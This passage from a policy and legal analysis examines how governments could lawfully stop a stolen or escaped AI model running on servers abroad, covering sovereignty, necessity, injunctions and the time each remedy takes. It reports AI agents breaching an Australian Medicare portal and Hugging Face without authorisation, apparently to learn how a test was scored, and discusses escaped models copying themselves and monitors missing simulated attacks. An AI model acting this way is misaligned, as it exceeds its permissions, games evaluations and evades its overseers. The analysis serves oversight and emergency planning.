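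The United States could not fully justify its gambling ban, because it had not shown that it applied the rules equally to domestic betting on horse races. An order that stopped a foreign model but left an equally capable domestic one running would have the same weakness. A government that applied the same test to both would have a much stronger case, since GATS allows measures necessary to protect public order, life or health.

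A state can also invoke an exception for essential security interests, including in an emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel interpreting a matching clause for trade in goods decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed, but gave the state wide discretion over its response. The exception would probably cover an order to suspend a model that was attacking power stations, but probably not an order based on commercial rivalry between AI companies.

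In practice, trade law does little to restrain a government from suspending a model. The gambling dispute began in 2003, and arbitrators did not set the permitted retaliation until 2007. Since the end of 2019, the appeals body has had too few members to hear new cases, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing. GATS also mainly protects foreign suppliers, so it does little for foreign customers when a country restrains its own company, as the United States did in June.

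Clauses that protect source code could also interfere with verification. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids a member to demand access to a company's source code as a condition of selling software there. It makes an exception for specific investigations and court cases, and it's unclear whether weights count as source code. The exception would probably cover a regulator that wanted to inspect a model after it was stopped, but it might not cover a standing requirement that every foreign developer deposit its weights with the government.

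### The example case

In the example case, A's government could send an order to the developer within hours, but the developer doesn't control the copy in C. The order might still be worth giving if officials feared that the thief was also using the developer's own service, or that the developer's other copies could be stolen in the same way.

A would do better to seek leverage over the hosting company. If A were the United States, officials could warn the company that it needed a licence, despite doubts about whether remote use is an export, or hint that its next shipment of chips might be at risk. A company with American customers and a large Nvidia order would probably close the account the same day, without first settling the legal question. Such a warning could work even if it had no sound legal basis, so it would be useful here but officials could abuse it in other cases.

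B's powers depend on how it classifies the host. If B were an EU state, Article 93 would not apply to a company that only rents out processors, and the Digital Services Act would be a better basis for action. If B were Britain and its bill had become law, a minister could direct the company to isolate the customer's servers, provided the company fell under the rules and the model threatened both its systems and national security.

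C's government has the strongest position, because it can send someone to the building if the host refuses. Vietnam's Article 12 or Korea's shutdown request might give officials there a reason to act without proving a crime, after a serious incident or when lives were in danger. In most other countries, officials would need a general power over public safety or network security, and in every country A can only ask them to act.

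## Acting without the host state's consent

If C refuses to help or never answers, A's government could itself try to stop the model. Government specialists could break into the servers over the internet and end the program without damaging the machines or entering C, much as police have reached infected computers in botnet takedowns. Under most governments' reading of international law, shutting down the model in C's data centre without C's consent would breach at least one rule, so A would need a justification.

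### Sovereignty

The *Lotus* judgment forbids a state to exercise its power on another's territory, but governments disagree about how that applies when officials act remotely. The best-known attempt to settle the question is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding work by a group of legal experts. As Tsvetelina van Benthem (2026) explains in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, under the manual a state can violate another's sovereignty either by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to its government. Policing is one of those functions, and the experts give the example of a state that takes over a botnet's command servers in another country, without consent, to gather evidence for a prosecution.

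*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) groups national positions by how much intrusion each would allow. The last two columns of the table apply those positions to a state that secretly copies a model and to a state that shuts a model down.

| Position | Who holds it | Copying weights from a server | Shutting the server down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach | African Union, France, Austria | Breach | Breach |
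| Access is a breach only if it causes damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with government functions | Japan, most Western states | Usually no breach | Breach, if the servers stop working or the shutdown counts as policing |
| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule | Britain | No breach | No breach, unless it amounts to intervention |
| No clear commitment | United States | Unclear | Unclear |

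Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strictest position. The African Union issued its statement on behalf of 55 states, but Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published positions of their own. Custom also depends on what states do. China and Russia both invoke sovereignty, but they are among the states that other governments most often accuse of hacking foreign networks. Kurosaki replies that a breach weakens a rule only when the state claims a right to act that way, and China and Russia deny the hacking. This is a good answer for those two states, but it doesn't cover Britain or the United States, whose practice would matter a great deal.

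### What a weak rule costs

Britain and the United States have kept the sovereignty rule weak or vague partly to leave room for their own intelligence services. Kurosaki argues this now exposes their AI companies. Copying weights doesn't damage the original or stop it working, so it falls below the threshold most Western states apply for a violation of sovereignty. It also doesn't force a government to change any policy, so it isn't intervention. If the theft breaks no rule, the victim state has no right to take countermeasures and can respond only with sanctions, indictments and diplomatic protests.

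Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen take the opposite view of such operations in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They conclude that sabotage, like espionage, is not unlawful in itself, and that a carefully designed operation might break no rule. But they test the operation against the rules on force and intervention, not against a separate rule of sovereignty, so a French or African government would reject the argument at the first step.

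A state's choice of rule should depend on whether it expects to intrude on others more often than they intrude on it. A weak rule helps A when it wants to shut down a server in C, but hurts A when C's spies copy its best model. Kurosaki seems right that the risk of such copying has grown for countries with leading AI companies. However, sovereignty binds only states, so neither version of the rule would make a private thief's conduct a breach of international law.

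### Intervention and the host state's own duty

The rule against intervention is narrower, forbidding one state to coerce another over matters that the other may decide freely, such as its elections or economic policy. *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* (Schmitt, 2020) says the intruder must intend to take a choice away from the other state. A shutdown aimed only at a thief probably doesn't meet that requirement. If C's government has decided to keep the model running, or uses it for public services, A would be overruling that government's decision, and C would have a much stronger claim of intervention.

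The host state also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody had proved who laid the mines, but in 1949 the court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

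Lawyers have begun to apply this duty to AI. Just Security describes it as arguably covering cross-border harm from AI agents, whether they malfunction or someone misuses them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the right to life, and would cover a system that has escaped human control. Because the duty applies only to harm that a state knowingly allows, C can claim ignorance, since few governments know what runs in their data centres. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) treats monitoring as part of the duty, which would weaken that excuse. A's request for help is also worth sending even if C will ignore it, because C can't then say that it didn't know. Some governments, however, doubt that the duty binds them in cyberspace at all.

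In the same judgment, the court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission three weeks after the explosions. Britain argued that it had needed to secure the evidence before it disappeared. The court found that Albania's failures reduced Britain's blame but did not excuse the operation. By analogy, C's failure to stop a dangerous model would not in itself entitle A to go in and stop it.

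### Consent and countermeasures

The standard list of justifications is in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. C would first have to show that A carried out the operation, which may be difficult if A concealed its involvement. A would then have to prove that its justification applies.

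Consent is the simplest legal basis. It must come from someone entitled to speak for C, and A must stay within its limits. A can't infer consent from silence, or from a belief that any sensible government would have agreed. The hosting company can't consent on C's behalf, even under Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, which covers only reading data. But consent works equally well whether a thief, a state or nobody directs the model. It suits a host state that is willing to help but lacks the technical staff, because A's specialists could start within an hour of an email from the right ministry.

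A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but is permitted because it responds to another state's unlawful act. A would have to prove that C broke an obligation owed to A. Ordinarily, A must also call on C to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States reject a strict notice requirement where notice would defeat the operation or reveal secret capabilities. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. Ending the program is easier to reverse than deleting the weights.

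The prior wrong is the main obstacle. If one of C's own agencies runs the model, its conduct counts as C's, however autonomously the system behaves, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains. If a private group runs it, A must show that C directed or effectively controlled the operation. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for this in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which held that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, was not enough. A can't meet that standard if nobody directs the system.

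According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 without instructions to do so, and the Australian government heard about it almost three months later. The US government hadn't directed the agents, and there is no public sign that it knew about the breach at the time. Australia therefore had no evident wrongful act by the United States to answer with a countermeasure, even though the company responsible was American.

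A could argue instead that C broke its own duty by doing nothing after A warned it. Schmitt accepts that such a breach can justify countermeasures against a private actor in C. A remote shutdown is an awkward countermeasure, however, because countermeasures are supposed to induce C to comply, and the shutdown does what C should have done itself. A might do better to withhold something that C values until C acts, but that takes time. If A wrongly blames C, it is liable even for an honest mistake, in the view of the International Law Commission and a majority of the Tallinn experts. If the operation also disables servers in a fourth country that did nothing wrong, A cannot justify that harm as a countermeasure.

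### Necessity

Necessity, under Article 25, does not require a wrong by anyone. A must show that:

- a grave and imminent peril threatens one of its essential interests
- the operation is the only way to protect that interest
- the operation does not seriously impair an essential interest of C, of any other state to which A owes the obligation, or of the international community
- A did not itself contribute to the situation

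Necessity is the only unilateral justification that clearly covers an AI system directed by no state. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a collection of national positions by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, confirms that a state can invoke it without first attributing the threat to a state. The Netherlands says that a state need not even determine the exact origin of the damage. Germany agrees that a state can act before it knows the origin, and counts large-scale loss of function as a grave peril even if nobody is hurt. Norway would accept an operation against infrastructure in a third country, though its example assumes that the original attack breached international law, which an escaped model's attack may not do.

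Governments also stress that the plea of necessity should rarely succeed. The Dutch position gives threats to the electricity grid, water supply or banks as examples, and expressly excludes mere inconvenience. A stolen model that writes software for its thief threatens a company's profits, which is far from enough. A model that is breaking into hospital systems might qualify. The plea is harder to sustain when the harm is only predicted. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers had forced it to abandon a dam project with its neighbour. The court held that a state is not the sole judge of its own necessity, and that Hungary had other ways to deal with the dangers. A government whose experts merely thought that a model might become uncontrollable would probably lose for similar reasons.

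The "only way" requirement is demanding because a lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient. A would have to try C's contact point and the hosting company first, or show that the damage would come before they could respond. C could also argue that A contributed to the danger, especially if the system escaped from a company that A's regulators had failed to supervise. A company's carelessness isn't automatically attributed to its government, but A would struggle to rely on the plea if it had approved or run the risky test. Even if the plea succeeds, A may owe compensation to the businesses whose servers went down.

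The closest precedent is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters, and began to spill its cargo. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, and governments later agreed a treaty for such emergencies. The case shows some tolerance for a state that destroys a foreign object to stop harm from spreading, but the wreck was not on another state's land. No international court appears to have ruled on necessity as a justification for a cyber operation, so A would be relying mainly on what about eight governments have said they would accept.

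### Self-defence and the Security Council

Article 51 of the UN Charter permits even the use of force in self-defence, but only in response to an armed attack. An operation that kills people or causes serious physical damage would qualify. Governments disagree about whether operations below that level do. France's 2019 position is the broadest that Schmitt reviews, and would include operations that cause considerable economic damage or a failure of critical infrastructure with significant consequences. A's response must also be necessary and proportionate, and A must report it to the Security Council immediately.

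A state claiming self-defence bears a heavy burden of proof. When the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged one of its warships, the International Court of Justice held in 2003 that the United States had to prove Iran's responsibility, and that highly suggestive evidence was not enough. For an attack by a private group, the United States and several other countries claim a right of self-defence if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. France takes a narrower view, as has the court in its judgments. The argument for self-defence is weaker still if no human is behind the system, because even the broader view assumes that someone is attacking. A could reply that victims need protection from the effects whoever caused them, but it would be arguing for new law. A simple remote shutdown needs no force, so necessity would usually be the safer plea.

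The Security Council could authorise the shutdown without C's consent. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it only has to decide that there is a threat to the peace, which need not come from a state. In 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as such a threat. Its non-military powers include interrupting communications, and it could order C to switch off the machines or authorise A to do so. No fixed standard of proof applies, but A would need the votes of nine of the fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

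The council can act fast when its members agree, as it did when it condemned the September 11 attacks the next day. According to State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, by July 2026 it had held scheduled debates on AI but no emergency session. The veto is the larger problem, because the United States and China, which have the most AI computing power, both have one. Authorisation is realistic if the model is in a small country without a powerful ally, or if the permanent members all feel threatened by it.

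### How the host state may read it

C's technicians would see an intruder with deep access to a data centre, and could not tell from the intrusion that A wanted to stop only one program. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes a strategy in which states threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects before those projects endanger them. A government that expects such sabotage may mistake a limited shutdown for the start of a wider attack, particularly if the same building serves its own ministries or AI laboratories. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024.

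A brief outage would fall far short of an armed attack even under the French test, so C could not lawfully respond with force. But if A's justification failed, C could take countermeasures, and officials under pressure may not wait for legal advice. A could lower the risk of retaliation by telling C's leaders as the operation began, naming the account, handing over the evidence and leaving everything else in the building alone. A should also be wary of using an autonomous AI tool, because Schmitt argues that a breach of sovereignty requires no intent, which would make A responsible for damage that nobody had planned.

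### The example case

If the customer in C is using the stolen model to write and sell software, a remote shutdown by A would very probably be unlawful. A's company has been wronged, but A itself faces no grave peril, and a private thief's conduct is not attributable to C. If C has ignored A's requests, A might have a complaint about C's lack of diligence, but even that is doubtful because the harm to A is mainly commercial.

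If the model starts attacking hospitals in A and C cannot be reached, necessity becomes a respectable argument, whether the customer ordered the attacks or has lost control of the system. However, the hosting company in B can close the account remotely, so A's operation is not the only way to stop the attacks until the company has refused or failed to respond in time. A also has reason to contact the company first because, if it closes the account by its own choice, no state has acted in C. If the company does not close the account, A should stop the program, leave the disks intact and tell C at once.

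If C's own intelligence service had rented the machines, A could treat the attacks on its hospitals as C's wrongdoing and take countermeasures. A would also face a government that could retaliate and had good reason to move the model somewhere better guarded.

All of this assumes that A can get into the servers. Unless its specialists already have access, they might need weeks to find a weakness in a well-run data centre. By then, A would struggle to argue that the peril was imminent or that its operation was the only way to avert it.

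## How fast existing law could stop a model abroad

A legal remedy accounts for only part of the time needed to stop a model. Someone must first notice the theft or escape and find the machines, and afterwards someone must check that the model has really stopped. The total is a sum of six steps:

*total time = detecting + locating + obtaining authority + serving or sending the order + carrying it out + verifying*

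Some steps can overlap, since lawyers can draft an application while engineers trace the servers. The sum also leaves out the time officials need to decide whether stopping the model is safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the usual argument for an off switch assumes people can interrupt the system without creating a greater hazard, which is harder if essential services depend on it.

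### Adding up the steps

Detection is often slow. In the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and 122 days in espionage cases (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). One kind of malware went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. A developer that discovered a theft that late might no longer have the download records it would want to show a judge. These figures also cover only intruders still in the victim's network, and someone who copies the weights and leaves may never trigger an alarm.

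Developers can react faster to their own systems. OpenAI's staff must now pause suspicious activity by its agents unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But this works only if the activity is detected. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and that it never caught half of them and caught only eight in all ten tests.

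Tracing the machines also takes time. Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face, even though the agents were running on its own computers. A developer whose model is on a stranger's servers has much less information to work with.

How long the next three steps take depends on the remedy. Table entries marked "est." are rough estimates, and the others come from cases, practitioners' accounts or legal deadlines.

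| Remedy | Obtaining authority | Serving or sending it | Carrying it out | Total once the machines are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary suspension by the host | None needed | Minutes (est.) | Minutes to hours (est.) | Hours (est.) |
| Emergency injunction | Within a week for xAI | Hours by email (est.); often months by formal service abroad | Hours (est.) | Days to weeks (est.) |
| Injunction after hearing both sides | About 10 weeks for hiQ, 11 for Waymo | Hours (est.) | Days (est.) | About 3 months (est.) |
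| Host state's own criminal case | Days (est.) | Hours (est.) | A day (est.) | Several days (est.) |
| European Investigation Order | 30 days, or 24 hours if evidence is at risk | Days (est.) | 90 days | About 4 months |
| Mutual legal assistance outside the EU | Months (est.) | Weeks (est.) | A day (est.) | Several months to over a year |
| Government order to the developer | 3 days from Fable 5's release | Minutes (est.) | 90 minutes in June 2026 | Days (est.), for the developer's own copies only |
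| Coordinated takedown | Months for Waledac, nearly 2 years for Emotet | Hours (est.) | Hours or days | Weeks for a few known data centres (est.) |
| Deletion order | Months or years (est.) | Days (est.) | 45 days for Rite Aid, 90 for Everalbum | Months or years (est.) |
| Remote operation without consent | Days (est.) | None | Weeks, to find a way in (est.) | Weeks (est.) |

Stopping a stolen model with an emergency injunction might take roughly 36 days: 14 to notice the theft, four to trace the machines, seven to get the order, one to serve it, one to carry it out and nine to look for other running copies. Getting and serving the order account for eight of those days. The tracing and search estimates come from July 2026, when OpenAI took four days to trace an attack to its own agents after Hugging Face announced it, and then nine to find every running version. If the legal steps instead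 required a six-month mutual legal assistance request, they would take up most of a total of nearly seven months.

These sums are only illustrative because the numbers come from different kinds of incident. They suggest that faster courts would help only modestly when the host is within a court's reach, and that faster cooperation between governments would help a great deal when it is not.

### Copying time

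A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can send a terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes. In the week allowed for the injunction above, it could send about 750 copies.

This comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways. Real transfers are often slower, because disks and long-distance connections can't always keep up. More importantly, a copy does nothing until someone runs it. If each copy of a trillion-weight model needs sixteen H100 chips, running 750 copies would take 12,000 chips, far more than a thief could rent without attracting attention. This limit is weaker for a smaller model, which needs fewer chips per copy.

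The comparison also understates the problem, because a careful thief makes spare copies on the first day, before anyone applies for an order. Even a court that could act in ten minutes would be too late to prevent the copying. Acting quickly can still limit the harm the running model does and help catch a thief who hasn't yet made copies.

### Several hosts

If several hosts are running copies of a model, it is not fully stopped until the slowest host complies. Suppose ten hosts each receive an order, and each has a 90 per cent chance of complying in time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply in time is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. With three hosts it would be about 73 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten comply in time, each would need about a 99 per cent chance of doing so.

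The 0.9 is an assumption and may be too high. According to Europol, companies met 76 per cent of EU authorities' cross-border requests for data in 2024, the best rate since its series of reports began. At that rate, the chance of ten successes out of ten is about 6 per cent. Requests for data are different from orders to stop a model, and 82 per cent of the 2024 requests went to Google and Meta, which have staff to handle them. A small cloud company might meet fewer. Sending the order can also be a problem, since 46 per cent of the judicial authorities surveyed said working out how and where to send requests was among their main difficulties when contacting foreign companies directly.

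The assumption that the hosts decide independently is also doubtful. Ten hosts that receive the same judgment with the same evidence may all accept it or all reject it, so the chance of complete success could be as high as 90 per cent. But if one host warns the customer, the other nine orders could fail. Running the trillion-weight model with all ten hosts would also take about 160 H100s, so a thief is more likely to run it with one or two hosts and store it with the rest.

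Whether stopping nine out of ten copies is good enough depends on the danger. If a thief is selling access to the model, this removes most of the business, but if the system can rent servers and copy itself, the remaining copy may be enough for it to start again.

Authorities improve their chances by acting in all the countries involved at once, as police do against botnets. In 2025, Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, set up 16 coordination centres for simultaneous operations and held 656 coordination meetings, according to Agence Europe's *European judicial cooperation, Eurojust activity continues to grow in 2025*. So joint operations in real time are still much rarer than planning meetings.

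### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

The best evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system comes from Perez's analysis of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Perez used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify separately what had stopped each system and, if nothing had, whether something could have. The instructions for both were fixed in advance. Perez left out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

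Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 per cent. The last column of the table indicates whether the means that worked in the other 241 would be available against a stolen copy abroad.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Against a stolen copy abroad |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | Unlikely, because the thief controls the copy |
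| An order from a government body | 58 | Only through the host or the host state |
| A court order | 41 | Only through the host or a court in the host state |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | Yes, if the provider is willing |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | Unlikely, because the thief can remove it |

The 80 per cent includes many incidents in which nobody sought a legal order, so it does not measure how often such orders fail. The coding rules also do not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For example, a Californian shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a small child in 2016, but the incident counts as having no stop. The rule seems hard to apply consistently, because Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018 does count as a stop.

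Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For agents and other highly autonomous systems, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so they provide little evidence about a model running on rented servers.

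The two language models' classifications matched in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that is only 0.46 and 0.32. Perez settled the disagreements by fixed rules and personally reviewed some of the hardest cases. The finding that most stops occur through institutions is fairly secure. The figure of 506 is weaker, because there is no measure of agreement for it and because harmful content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, counted as a legal gap under the rules. Someone who thought platforms lacked the technology to screen such content would classify many of those cases differently.

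In these results, systems are most often stopped because the developer chooses to withdraw the product, an option it loses if the model is stolen. The results are broken down by type of harm and autonomy, so they do not show whether systems are stopped less often when the machines are in another country.

### Not knowing who is behind an attack

The choice of remedy often depends on who is responsible. RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might act without knowing this in an exercise it ran four times in 2025, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. In all, 50 people, including current and former officials, played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first had to respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second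 part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

The participants wanted incompatible responses to different attackers. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting with no one directing it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Mobilising against China while seeking its close cooperation would be very hard.

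A requesting state would face a similar choice on a smaller scale. If a private thief is running the model in C, A should send C the evidence and ask for help. If C's intelligence service is running it, the same request would warn the operator. Countermeasures require a wrongful act by C, and mutual legal assistance requires a suspected crime, so A can't choose between them until it has some idea who is responsible.

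Participants in the RAND exercise also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Having a host suspend a single account has the same advantage. But the participants thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut down particular systems, and wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and stopping them before a crisis.

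The script set the one-week delay before attribution, so the exercise does not measure how long attribution takes. The players also represented only the American government, so it is unknown how Beijing would have answered a request for help.

### A known company and a cooperative host state

Suppose the customer in the example case is a registered company using its own name, and C wants to help. Once the developer has found the copy, it can use almost every remedy. The host could suspend the account within hours, and C's police could secure the disks within several days. The company would have reason to obey an injunction because it has money and a reputation to lose. A deletion order would take longer, but the company's sworn statement that it had complied would be somewhat credible.

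C's safety regulators might be able to act quickly too, if C's law gave them power over AI systems. Perez describes how aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause of its two crashes. China acted on 11 March, the European regulator and others on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. Each authority already had clear power to ground the aircraft and knew which planes to stop.

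Detection is the first step likely to fail, because the company could use the model privately for months without the developer knowing. If the developer did find out, but the company said it had trained the model itself, the host might wait for a judge to rule, and a preliminary injunction could take two or three months instead of a few days.

### Rented servers in several countries

Suppose that someone has rented servers in several countries under different false names, and that the developer has found one account. The first step to fail is locating the others. The best leads are in the first host's records, which authorities might wait from ten days to many months to get. Each new account may lead to another company in another country, and the search starts again.

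Voluntary suspension and emergency injunctions still work against each account the developer finds, but using them one at a time warns the customer. If the model is attacking hospitals, the authorities should stop the known copy at once and accept that they may lose track of the rest. If it is only writing software for sale, it is usually better to find the other accounts before acting. With cooperative hosts and governments, stopping all the accounts together might take several weeks from the first discovery, or months if one country is slow.

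If no one is directing the system, tracing payments and logins may lead only to stolen identities. Barnett and colleagues suggest that watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's outputs, and tools that detect AI-written text could help locate the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) would match the response to the severity of the incident, from isolating particular systems to cutting off computing power and coordinating internationally. Under existing contracts, hosts could cut off the accounts they recognised as the system's, but prosecutors might have no crime on which to base a request abroad.

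### An uncooperative state or open weights

If C refuses to help, the first step to fail is obtaining effective authority, because nobody in C has to carry out an order from A's courts. A's best remaining option is to pressure the hosting company in B. If the host were instead a local company in C with no foreign business, A could threaten its supply of chips or, in a grave emergency, try a remote operation. Otherwise, A must wait until C agrees to help, and that wait has no upper limit.

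Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, a takedown notice can still remove the file from a website within a day or so, but nobody has a list of everyone who kept a copy, so they can't all be found. Most of them may also be acting lawfully, which leaves a court with no reason to order them to delete anything. Even if the law required deletion and each of 1,000 people had an independent 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply is about 1 in 23,000.

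Governments with the legal power to do so could still order large hosts on their territory to refuse to run such a model. That would restrict large-scale use but have little effect on models small enough to run on personal computers. Barnett and colleagues also recommend fail-safe mechanisms in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which would limit the damage from a model that nobody can withdraw.

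## Proposed international arrangements

Governments could close some of these gaps by agreeing in advance what each will do when another reports a dangerous model on its territory. The lightest obligation would be to pass on warnings and offer help. A heavier one would be to carry out another state's order to suspend a model, and the heaviest would be to admit inspectors and obey an international body. Perez surveyed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the G7's code of conduct and the OECD's principles, and found that none contains a binding requirement to stop a system.

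### Warnings and assistance

The nearest precedent for a duty to warn comes from nuclear safety. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the notification convention, a state must warn others "forthwith" of an accident that could spread significant radiation across its borders, and must give the accident's nature, time and exact location. Under the assistance convention, a state can ask others for experts and equipment even if the accident happened elsewhere. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help, but it doesn't have to help.

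A similar pair of conventions for AI would mainly help countries detect and locate a copy. If a model escaped from a developer in country A and A suspected it was running in country C, A would have to warn C at once and pass on any traces, such as addresses and payment details. If C lacked specialists, it could ask A for help and consent to a remote shutdown in the same request.

A state with a duty to notify others of an escaped model can still stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. An escaped model would be easier to hide because it releases no cloud that neighbouring states could measure. Still, the duty requires a state to give up very little sovereignty, and it gives officials who want to disclose an escape a legal reason to do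 so.

Some AI companies already have to report incidents, but to their own regulators. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Perez notes that California's law doesn't specify what officials should do with the reports they receive. He also cites a 2026 proposal from the Future Society, a policy group, to give bodies that respond to cross-border incidents a statutory right to see the data.

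States would also have to agree on what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and detection criteria. It also recommends that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting, and that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols.

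These recommendations are not treaty text, and they would speed up the decision to ask for help without obliging a host state to give it. A threshold based on test results could also miss real cases because models may behave differently in tests, as Somani and colleagues acknowledge. It might be better to base the duty to notify on a plain fact, such as a developer's discovery that its model is running on machines it doesn't control.

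### Matching the response to the incident

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, an unofficial framework by one American researcher, sets out what states might do after a warning. It distinguishes accidental incidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial ones, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. Each type has three levels of severity.

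| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against them |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with an international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

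The framework recommends circuit breakers for accidental incidents, which act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. It recommends deliberate escalation for adversarial incidents, with officials authorising each step. It also advises against lifting the measures too early, because a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices.

The distinction is sensible, but officials may not be able to draw it in time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and only on 26 August did an independent investigation report that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. The framework also does not try to settle the geopolitics of stopping a system that has spread worldwide, which it says will require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty.

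China's planning matters because a warning is useful only if its recipient can act on it. In February 2025, China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, the same four phases China uses for natural disasters.

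Zhang and colleagues consider the preparations underdeveloped. They find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want regulators to make developers test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Neither the plan nor their proposal would oblige China to stop a model at another country's request, but an official in A would at least be dealing with a government that treats an AI emergency as a real possibility.

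### Drafting the treaty before the crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London research institute Chatham House, argues that binding agreement on AI may become possible only after a crisis, and that states should therefore draft the texts now. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. Governments could move quickly once they were ready to agree because an American-led draft had existed for years.

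Chatham House recommends agreeing in advance on a draft's main obligations and approach to enforcement, and dividing the rest into modules that states can choose from to suit the crisis. It also proposes emergency hotlines between governments. Governments would have national powers to impose temporary restrictions, which would take effect automatically under defined conditions and be subject to court oversight. Teams of experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes would help diagnose the problem and respond to it.

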